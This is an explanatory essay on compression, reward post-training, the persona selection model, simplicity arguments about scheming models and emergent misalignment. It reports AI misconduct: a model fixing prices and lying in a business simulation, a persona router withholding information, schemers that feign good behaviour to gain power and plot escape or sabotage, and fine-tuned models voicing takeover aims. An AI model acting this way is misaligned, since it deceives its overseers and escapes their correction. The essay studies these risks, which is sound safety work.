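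A perfect predictor of human text can produce any behaviour that occurs in that text, but no other. That behaviour includes fraud, flattery and plans to gain power. If 2% of the letters with a certain opening are scams, the predictor continues that opening as a scam 2% of the time. If the prompt is the first half of a scam, the predictor almost always writes the second half. If skilled writers wrote the original scams, making a model's predictions more accurate will also make its scams more convincing.

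### Measuring goal-directedness

If we cannot tell from loss whether a system pursues goals, we can try to measure its behaviour directly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reviews several proposals for doing this. MacDermott and colleagues define a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming that it is optimizing for that goal. Suppose that a mouse in a maze chooses between two paths at each junction and turns towards some cheese nine times out of ten. If we assume nothing about its goal, each choice takes 1 bit to encode. A predictor that gives the turn towards the cheese a probability of 90% needs only 0.47 bits on average. There would be no such saving for a mouse that wandered at random.

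Under this measure, a system counts as having a goal when attributing one to it shortens the description of its behaviour. In this sense, a system can be described as both a compressor and an agent, and compression can be used to identify it as an agent.

A language model can score low on a task because it lacks ability or because it is not very goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure a model's abilities separately, calculate how well it could do a larger task if it used them fully, and compare this with its actual performance. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on the internal activity of networks trained with sparse or dense feedback, and treat sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness.

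Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One problem is deciding what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and all three explain its path. The measure also has trouble with outcomes the system can't avoid. If the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path is optimal for reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals a system can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal depends on how one models the situation. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

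Identifying a network's goal from its internals is also difficult, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a separate classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights.

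The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The networks sorted points into classes and did not choose actions for their consequences, so they had no goals in the sense used here. Also, although one method of reading the weights failed, the information may still be there. One could find out which task a network had learned by running it on examples of both.

The problem of defining the goal is more serious, because it is the same problem as choosing between rules that fit the same data. Experiments can settle particular cases. If a researcher puts a piece of yellow soap in the maze and the mouse ignores it, the mouse is not simply after something yellow. But some finer distinctions always remain untested. The answer also depends on which goals the researcher considers, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The measure is therefore relative, but it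 can still be useful if the goal it identifies correctly predicts behaviour in new situations. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may have practical value, and recommend observing systems in realistic simulations with other agents.

*Agentic System as Compressor* measures the usefulness of a whole system of models, tools and feedback. It counts the extra bits needed to reproduce a target, such as the answer to a question, when the sender and receiver both have the system. A component's value is the number of bits it saves. For 100 questions that require facts from several documents, a small language model needed an average of 24.5 bits per answer without documents, 6.2 with the relevant ones and 21.5 with irrelevant ones.

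Measuring in bits shows progress on very hard tasks that a success rate would miss. If a tool raises the probability of success from 2^(−100) to 2^(−10), the system still fails almost every time, but the code length falls by 90 bits. The method also measures how much extra computation helps. When a system compressed short stories into summaries from which it could recreate the plot, trying 64 summaries instead of one reduced the average code length from 292 to 128 bits.

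In the chess experiment described earlier, the code still took 6.5 bits per move with a list of legal moves. Chess positions typically offer about 30 legal moves, so giving each the same probability would take only about 5 bits. The list helped, but the language model's probabilities for the legal moves made the code longer than equal probabilities would have.

In another experiment, the system had to generate proteins that passed tests for membership of a protein family. Feedback on failed attempts raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and reduced the average code length from 403 to 28 bits. When the system failed, it had to encode the original protein in full, which took roughly 1,200 bits. Avoiding this in 30 cases out of 100 explains almost all of the reduction, so the code length adds little information beyond the success rate. The paper acknowledges that the results also depend on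 the task, the computing budget, the standard for an acceptable answer and the order in which the components are added.

The score measures how much a system helps to produce a given target, which is a kind of capability. A better search engine improves the score without giving the system new goals. An assistant that finds the right documents because it was built to help its user would get the same score as one that finds them to win trust it plans to abuse.

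## What post-training on rewards adds to a predictor

In pretraining, a model predicts text that already exists, so it isn't rewarded for the text's effects. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, and training makes that text more or less likely depending on the result. The trained model may still be a kind of predictor, and researchers disagree about how much the reward adds.

### From matching text to raising reward

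A common method for mathematics problems is to have the model write several answers and a program check each one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above the group's average, and lowers it for the others. If no program can check the answers, as with a letter of condolence, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. Its score serves as the reward.

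Suppose a coding assistant finishes more tasks when it runs a test before handing in its work. Rewarding it for finished tasks will make it run tests more often, even if the programmers who wrote its training text seldom did. Rewarding good results favours the steps that lead to them, which pushes the model towards goal-directed behaviour. But this doesn't show whether the trained model runs tests for what they achieve or just out of habit.

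Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone is a poor objective for a language model. If only the average reward counts, the best strategy is to write the highest-scoring text every time. If a model can write thousands of birthday messages that score 0.90 and one that scores 0.91, it does best by sending everybody the one that scores 0.91. This holds even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward variety. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarising and story writing, where models became repetitive and less fluent.

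### The best model under a penalty

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let P₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a text x, and P(x) the probability after training. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(P, P₀).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, now measured in nats. It is the average of ln(P(x)/P₀(x)) over the texts that the new model writes. β is the penalty per nat.

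To find the best P, consider the distribution

P*(x) = P₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln(P*(x)/P₀(x)) + β ln Z. With this in place of the reward, the objective becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(P, P*).

Only the second term depends on P. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is P = P*. Each text's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

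If one behaviour earns 1 point more than anything else the model might do, the formula multiplies its odds by e^(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | A behaviour at 0.1% rises to | A behaviour at one in a million rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

Code lengths explain why the outcome changes sharply between β = 1 and β = 0.1. A behaviour with probability 0.1% under the base model takes about 10 bits to encode. The reward is equivalent to 1.4 bits at β = 1 and 14.4 bits at β = 0.1, so only the second exceeds the 10 bits. A low pretraining loss can guarantee that a behaviour is rare in ordinary text, but this gives little protection if later training rewards the behaviour and the penalty is weak.

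A strong penalty limits how much post-training can raise the probability of any text. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight β, the optimal model makes no text more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was before post-training, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1.

### Reading the result as Bayesian updating

The formula for P* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In their example, the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that the text is inoffensive.

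Suppose the base model's replies are polite 60% of the time, blunt 30% and abusive 10%, and that the three kinds are inoffensive with probability 99%, 50% and 1%, respectively. At β = 1, the optimum is about 80% polite, 20% blunt and 0.1% abusive. Drawing replies from the base model and discarding each one with the probability that it is offensive would produce the same mixture without further training. The trained model here is the base model's prediction of a reply, given that the reply is inoffensive.

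When β is below 1, the formula counts the same evidence more than once. At β = 0.5 it squares the three probabilities, as if two independent readers had approved the reply. At β = 0.1 it raises them to the tenth power, which treats one judgment as ten independent ones and also counts any mistake in the reward ten times.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Training on reward without the penalty leads to collapse. A related method, which isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, moves the model towards a target distribution and gives comparable results. They therefore attribute the success to the target distribution.

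The proof by Korbak and colleagues concerns the optimum of the penalised objective, and many developers train differently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the penalty as optional in training on mathematics and code. Stopping early also keeps a model close to its base. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe that the proof covers early stopping but still find the result suggestive, because in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at the same distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from the base model in training on human feedback.

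Even where the proof applies exactly, describing the result of post-training as "a predictor updated on evidence" rules out very little. If the base model P₀ gives every text some probability, then any model P is the Bayesian update of P₀ on the reward r(x) = β ln(P(x)/P₀(x)). This includes a model that performs well only to gain power later. The actual reward and the size of β determine which model to expect.

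### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

If reward multiplies the probabilities the base model already assigns to outputs, training may only bring out abilities the model already had. Accuracy can't show whether this is the case, because a model that has an ability but doesn't use it and a model that lacks it can both score 0% before training and 95% after.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to count the bits that a model had to take from its training data. Their measure starts from the prequential code, in which the model encodes each answer before training on it. For n examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

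EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the code length of answer i at the moment it arrives, and L_test is the finished model's average code length on new examples. Regret, described earlier, subtracts the finished model's code length on the training data. EDL uses new data instead, so memorised answers don't count. If the answers are random, nothing that the model learns helps with new ones, and the expected EDL is zero.

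Suppose two models each train on 1,000 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and end at 0.1 bits per new answer. The first reaches that level after a single example. Its prequential code length is 2 + 999 × 0.1 = 101.9 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an excess description length (EDL) of 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set and averages about 1.05 bits per answer, so its EDL is about 950 bits. Both finish with the same loss, but the second needed about 500 times as much information to get there.

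A single example can be enough when training only has to select among abilities the model already has. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of answer is wanted. Teaching a new ability takes more examples because the ability may have many parts. If a task depends on 20 facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 72 examples on average to cover them all. As fewer facts remain to be learned, each new one adds more to what the model can do with the others.

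As the data set grows, EDL per example falls steadily in elicitation but can rise before falling in teaching, which helps distinguish the two. Learning the answer format also produces an early burst of improvement, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

Companion experiments used Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The patterns appeared in arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and EDL fell to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the answers. In the most informative experiment, they first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and needed 10 to 100 times less information. Because the researchers had created the earlier skill themselves, this is good evidence that EDL depends on what a model can already do.

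Training can bring out a model's latent abilities with very little information. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 weights take 3,200 bits. Someone with very little data or computing power may therefore be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is latent in a model, and a test that only prompts the model could miss it.

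EDL depends on the training method, and it measures how much prediction improves but not how the model achieves this. It also gives little weight to rare cases, since a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs adds only 0.01 bits per example to the expected improvement. More importantly for training on rewards, Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, where there are correct answers to encode, and have not yet extended it to reinforcement learning.

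### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

To study reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly compared how many problems a model solves in a given number of attempts before and after training. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reward training only makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should solve more problems than the original on a single attempt and lose that lead as the number of attempts grows.

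Yue and colleagues found that base models solve more problems than their reward-trained versions when both get many attempts, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They conclude that the base model's abilities limit what reward training can achieve, whereas imitating a stronger model's solutions can add new abilities. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also finds that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve.

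Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain one cause. In the common method, each answer's influence on training is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all these values are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a correct answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

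Cai and colleagues therefore had a teacher write worked solutions for 20 problems. They measured how many attempts the model needed for each problem, up to 256, and chose ten that took just over 32 attempts and ten just beyond the limit of 256. They trained the model on these solutions and then on rewards, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The new steps presumably came from the teacher, so the result shows that reward training can build on an ability once something else has introduced it.

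Some evidence also suggests that counting correct answers understates what reward training does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By that standard, reward-trained models did better than their base models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded otherwise from reading solutions by hand, but they read only a small sample.

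In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the token choices that account for the gain from reward training. They tested a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reward training raised its accuracy on a single try from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the reward-trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, which is about 90% of the gain from reward training.

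Part of the gain required changing only the first word. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Other habits did not transfer. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when a fixed rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The benefit seems to come from making the right choice at the right moment, which a simple rule can't do. Replacing 4% of the tokens still meant about 250 replacements per solution, since these solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens.

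With 256 attempts, the base model and the reward-trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the mixture of the two solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own results at 256 attempts suggest, perhaps because the mixture kept more of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that reward training produced solutions the base model could never find.

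For long tasks, the distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching one matters less in practice. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 90% to 99%. The chance of finishing without a mistake rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%. The base model could in principle already do the task, but it would almost certainly fail in all of 256 attempts. These studies also used fairly small open models, so they don't show how much reward training contributed to the mathematical proofs of 2026.

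### The persona selection model

Post-training could change an assistant's aims without giving it new abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. It proposes that post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with that character. Anthropic's short summary of the essay, also titled *The persona selection model*, describes the Assistant after post-training as still a human-like persona, "just a more tailored one".

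Under this theory, developers can predict the effect of training a model to give the reply y to the message x by asking what sort of character would say y in that situation. The Assistant should become more like that character. This offers an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. It also explains why developers can prevent broad misalignment by having the user's message in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then no longer a sign of malice.

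Training a model on facts about a character can change how it plays that character, even without examples of the behaviour. Some of the best evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had never trained on Pangolin's replies.

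Assistants also describe themselves in ways that no developer would plausibly have trained. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters, and it was already present in the base models. In another study, under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to find, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

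The theory is hard to refute with strange behaviour, because almost any odd behaviour could be explained as a model playing a character badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failing, because it expected the Assistant both to be knowledgeable and to say "No" to questions that look like tricks.

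### Where the agency might lie

Assistants can already pursue goals in a practical sense. In a simulation where it had to maximize a business's profits, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues ask whether all such agency comes from the Assistant persona or some of it has another source.

On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and every goal belongs to a simulated character. Post-training may change the character or add something like a content filter, but it doesn't create a new agent. The strictest form of this view is the Bayesian reading, in which the trained model still predicts text and the training examples serve as evidence.

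The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holds that the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Those goals might be quite unlike a person's, and the network could stop playing the Assistant in unfamiliar circumstances. The Assistant's character would then be a poor guide to what the system will do.

In the "router" view, which lies between these, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that selects which persona to use. If developers reward engagement, for instance, the mechanism could switch personas until one holds the user's attention, even though no persona has that goal. Marks and colleagues also show how a router could deceive. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics.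 It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Because Bob is telling the truth, a search for a dishonest persona would find none, even though the system as a whole withholds information it could give.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most agency to come from personas. First, post-training may teach models little that is new, though they say this is poorly understood. One study found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar ciphers, but another found that small models could learn hard chess puzzles, apparently from scratch. Second, pretraining has already produced flexible machinery for simulating agents, and adapting it is simpler than building a new agent.

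Reinforcement learning can create agency without personas. Networks trained from random weights, without any human games, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. More post-training gives reinforcement learning more opportunity to do something similar in a language model. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their theory predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they consider it plausible that this will change.

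### The coin-flip test

One experiment bears directly on whether a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads means finding the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, which is among the model's most preferred tasks. Tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which is among its least preferred. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

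The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five others and swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The swap rules out a simple bias towards the word "heads". The post-trained model gave substantially higher probabilities to the outcomes that led to its preferred tasks, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

Nothing in the message makes heads more likely, so the preference made the model a worse compressor. Counting only heads and tails, the model's probabilities for the original message were about 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Encoding fair coin flips with these probabilities takes 3.2 bits per flip on average, compared with 1 bit at even odds. The effect also appeared in the user's part of the conversation, although post-training mainly shapes the Assistant's replies.

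In another test, the model received the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, outside any conversation, and always changed the subject. Marks and colleagues conclude that post-trained models are not purely predictive. Yet outside conversations, these models usually behave much like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

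The coin-flip result fits several views about agency. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters the network simulates, including the user. Another possibility is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations strongly favour any of these explanations.

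The test also doesn't show whether the preference is goal-directed, meaning that the model chooses an output for its consequences. The model may just have learned to avoid words that appear next to a harmful request. One could check by adding to the message that the user will ignore the coin and assign the dice problem either way. If the model had favoured heads to get the dice problem, its rate of heads should return to about 50%, whereas a learned aversion to the wording would probably remain.

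## Whether simplicity favours some goals over others

Even if training has given a model a goal, we can't tell which one from its good behaviour in training, because many goals can lead to the same rewarded answers, just as two leap-year rules fit every year from 1901 to 2099. A simplicity bias tends to favour the shorter of two such rules, which is how networks come to rely on shortcuts. Some researchers argue that the same bias would select among goals and would favour dangerous ones.

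### Search as a short program

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, with an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, though "learned optimizer" is a plainer name.

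One reason to expect learned optimizers is that a search procedure can replace a huge number of stored responses, as in the chess example. Suppose a robot has to find the door in a million mazes of 100 squares each. A table that gives one of four directions for every square takes 200 million bits. A program that searches for a route might take 4,000 bits, and it also works in new mazes. If training favours compact solutions, it should favour the search. The program also needs an objective, such as "reach a door", but this adds very little to its length.

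Other short objectives may do equally well in training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, a robot with the second objective will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. If the network can represent redness more easily than doors, a simplicity bias favours the wrong objective.

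In 2023, Langosco and colleagues found a similar error in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Their network learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. "Go right" may be the shorter rule, but it fails in those episodes, so a small amount of varied data can make the intended rule the better choice. The experiment doesn't show whether the network searched internally for a way to reach the coin.

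The compression argument for learned optimizers has two weaknesses. First, a Python program can repeat a step many times with one short instruction, but a network without loops needs separate weights for every repetition. This matters less for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because it uses the same weights for every token. Second, searching takes time, so a training process that limits computation may favour stored responses. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* is deliberately limited to theoretical considerations, and describes the conditions that produce learned optimizers as very poorly understood.

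### Why a schemer's goal could be simpler

A model that is honest because it values honesty needs a goal that refers to honesty. A schemer, which performs well in training to gain power later, could have almost any long-term goal, because power helps with most of them, so training could give it whichever is simplest. In 2022, Evan Hubinger compared the simplicity of the two kinds of model by dividing a model's description into its knowledge of the world, its procedure for pursuing goals, and the goal itself. He assumed that only the goal differs between schemers and other models.

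The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He points out that "simple" can mean at least two things here. One is that the network's algorithm would be short if someone rewrote it in a programming language such as Python. Like Kolmogorov complexity, this measure depends on the choice of language, which could decide a close comparison between two goals. The other is that the algorithm uses few of the network's parameters (its weights). Carlsmith prefers this second meaning because it suggests why training might favour simpler goals. They would leave more parameters free to improve performance elsewhere.

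He also warns against using "simple" to mean just "probable". If 1,000 people are equally likely to have committed a murder and half of them are men, the hypothesis that the murderer is a man takes only one bit to establish. If that makes it simple, then "simple hypotheses are more likely" is true by definition and gives no reason to expect one goal over another.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simple goal could save. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes a million parameters, so a schemer whose goal took one parameter would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the total.

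But a schemer needs the concept of honesty too, since it has to look honest in training. The comparison should therefore count only the parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. One can imagine the model's concepts as entries in a database and its goal as a pointer to one of them. With 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), a pointer takes no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing to honesty instead of the simplest goal takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith doubts that real networks store goals so neatly, but the estimate suggests that a simpler goal would save only a tiny fraction of the model's parameters.

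Whether 50 bits matters depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions. Fifty parameters are a negligible share of the model's capacity. But if the probability of ending up with a model were proportional to 2^(−length), as in Solomonoff's predictor, saving 50 bits would multiply a schemer's odds by about 10^15. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training follows this rule. Even if it did, a small difference in performance could outweigh the saving. If scheming added 0.0001 bits to the loss on each training example, the added loss over 500,000 examples would cancel the 50-bit saving.

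The argument also implies that if training strongly favours simple goals, and the simplest long-term goal happens to be "maximize hydrogen", then a model trained to collect gold coins should end up trying to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of this strange result. One could reply that goals related to the training task are simpler for the model, but this would also favour the goal the developers intended. Strong pressure towards simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming, because a model that schemes to protect its current goal gains nothing if training then replaces that goal with a simpler one.

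### The extra computation

Scheming requires reasoning that an honest model can skip. According to Carlsmith, a schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, whether it could now escape or take over, and how to avoid being caught if it sabotages its developers' work. He expects checking for opportunities to escape or take over to be harder than deciding to behave well, because developers may set traps.

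For a rough estimate, he imagines a network that can carry out up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten steps, scheming uses 0.1% of the available computation. His larger estimate of the saving from a simple goal was only 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs this saving.

These percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows how training trades one off against the other. A model might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion and reuse it. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and adds that both effects may be too small to matter compared with choices such as when to stop training.

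### Counting goals

A related argument is based on the number of goals rather than their length: many more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to behave well for the intended reasons, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize.

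In one example, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 training problems has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. The network generalized anyway, although networks can also represent functions that don't generalize. When Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new data, the resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on the test.

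Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the share of goals that lead to scheming may depend on whether one counts sentences, programs or settings of a network's weights.

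Counting the settings of the weights avoids the absurd conclusion about addition. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of weights. A function that fixes 100 of those bits leaves 900 free, so 2^900 settings produce it, compared with 2^800 for a function that fixes 200. Simpler functions fix fewer bits, so far more settings produce them. In comments on the essay, Hubinger and others defended a counting argument of this kind, and one commenter called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin.

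Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. They say a network trained to add could output a constant outside its training set, which is simpler than adding. But the network must also fit the training set, and, as with modular addition, the rule is far shorter than a list of the training answers. The parody therefore fails, because simplicity correctly favours the network that adds.

The same counting method can also imply that schemers are rarer than honest models. A free choice among 2^50 goals gives schemers up to 50 bits of extra freedom. But if their additional reasoning fixes 1,000 bits that an honest model leaves free, they are rarer by a factor of at least 2^950. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning may take extra parameters, but nobody has measured how many.

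In his reply to the essay, he defended a weaker use of counting. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it would be odd to feel sure that he didn't eat Chinese food. Learning that Bob played golf last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, would reveal little about his taste in food. Likewise, the fact that networks generalize doesn't show that training avoids schemers. He accepts that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh the count.

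This is a fair defence of taking scheming seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely scheming is. Belrose and Pope estimate the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%, and refuting a counting argument can't justify so low a figure. They also give some direct reasons, but only briefly. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

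They also question whether a trained system would pursue an internal objective coherently. In their example, a language model proposes plans for a hospital, and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considers a huge number of plans, it may choose one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, which exploits the classifier's errors rather than finding a clever way to avoid lawsuits. This shows that an internal score can be a poor guide to what a system does, though the system could still do a lot of harm.

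### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Nobody can yet compare the simplicity of two goals inside a large model, but emergent misalignment allows a related comparison between a narrow harmful behaviour and a broad one. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code in 2025, the model expressed harmful aims, such as taking over the world, in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

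Training on insecure code rewards "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" equally. Experts surveyed before publication did not expect models to become harmful in general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) made this effect easier to study by introducing new sets of harmful examples. Models trained on them gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights.

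In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues then asked why fine-tuning leads to the broad behaviour. In an early version of the experiment, they trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When the share of bad examples was low enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

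To get a narrow solution, they had to penalise changes on other subjects directly. Training minimized

loss on bad medical advice + λ × divergence from the original model on other subjects,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore represent the narrow behaviour, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

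They compared the two solutions in three setups. In each, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition to the model. The simplest addition was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the activations at one layer. The other two were LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

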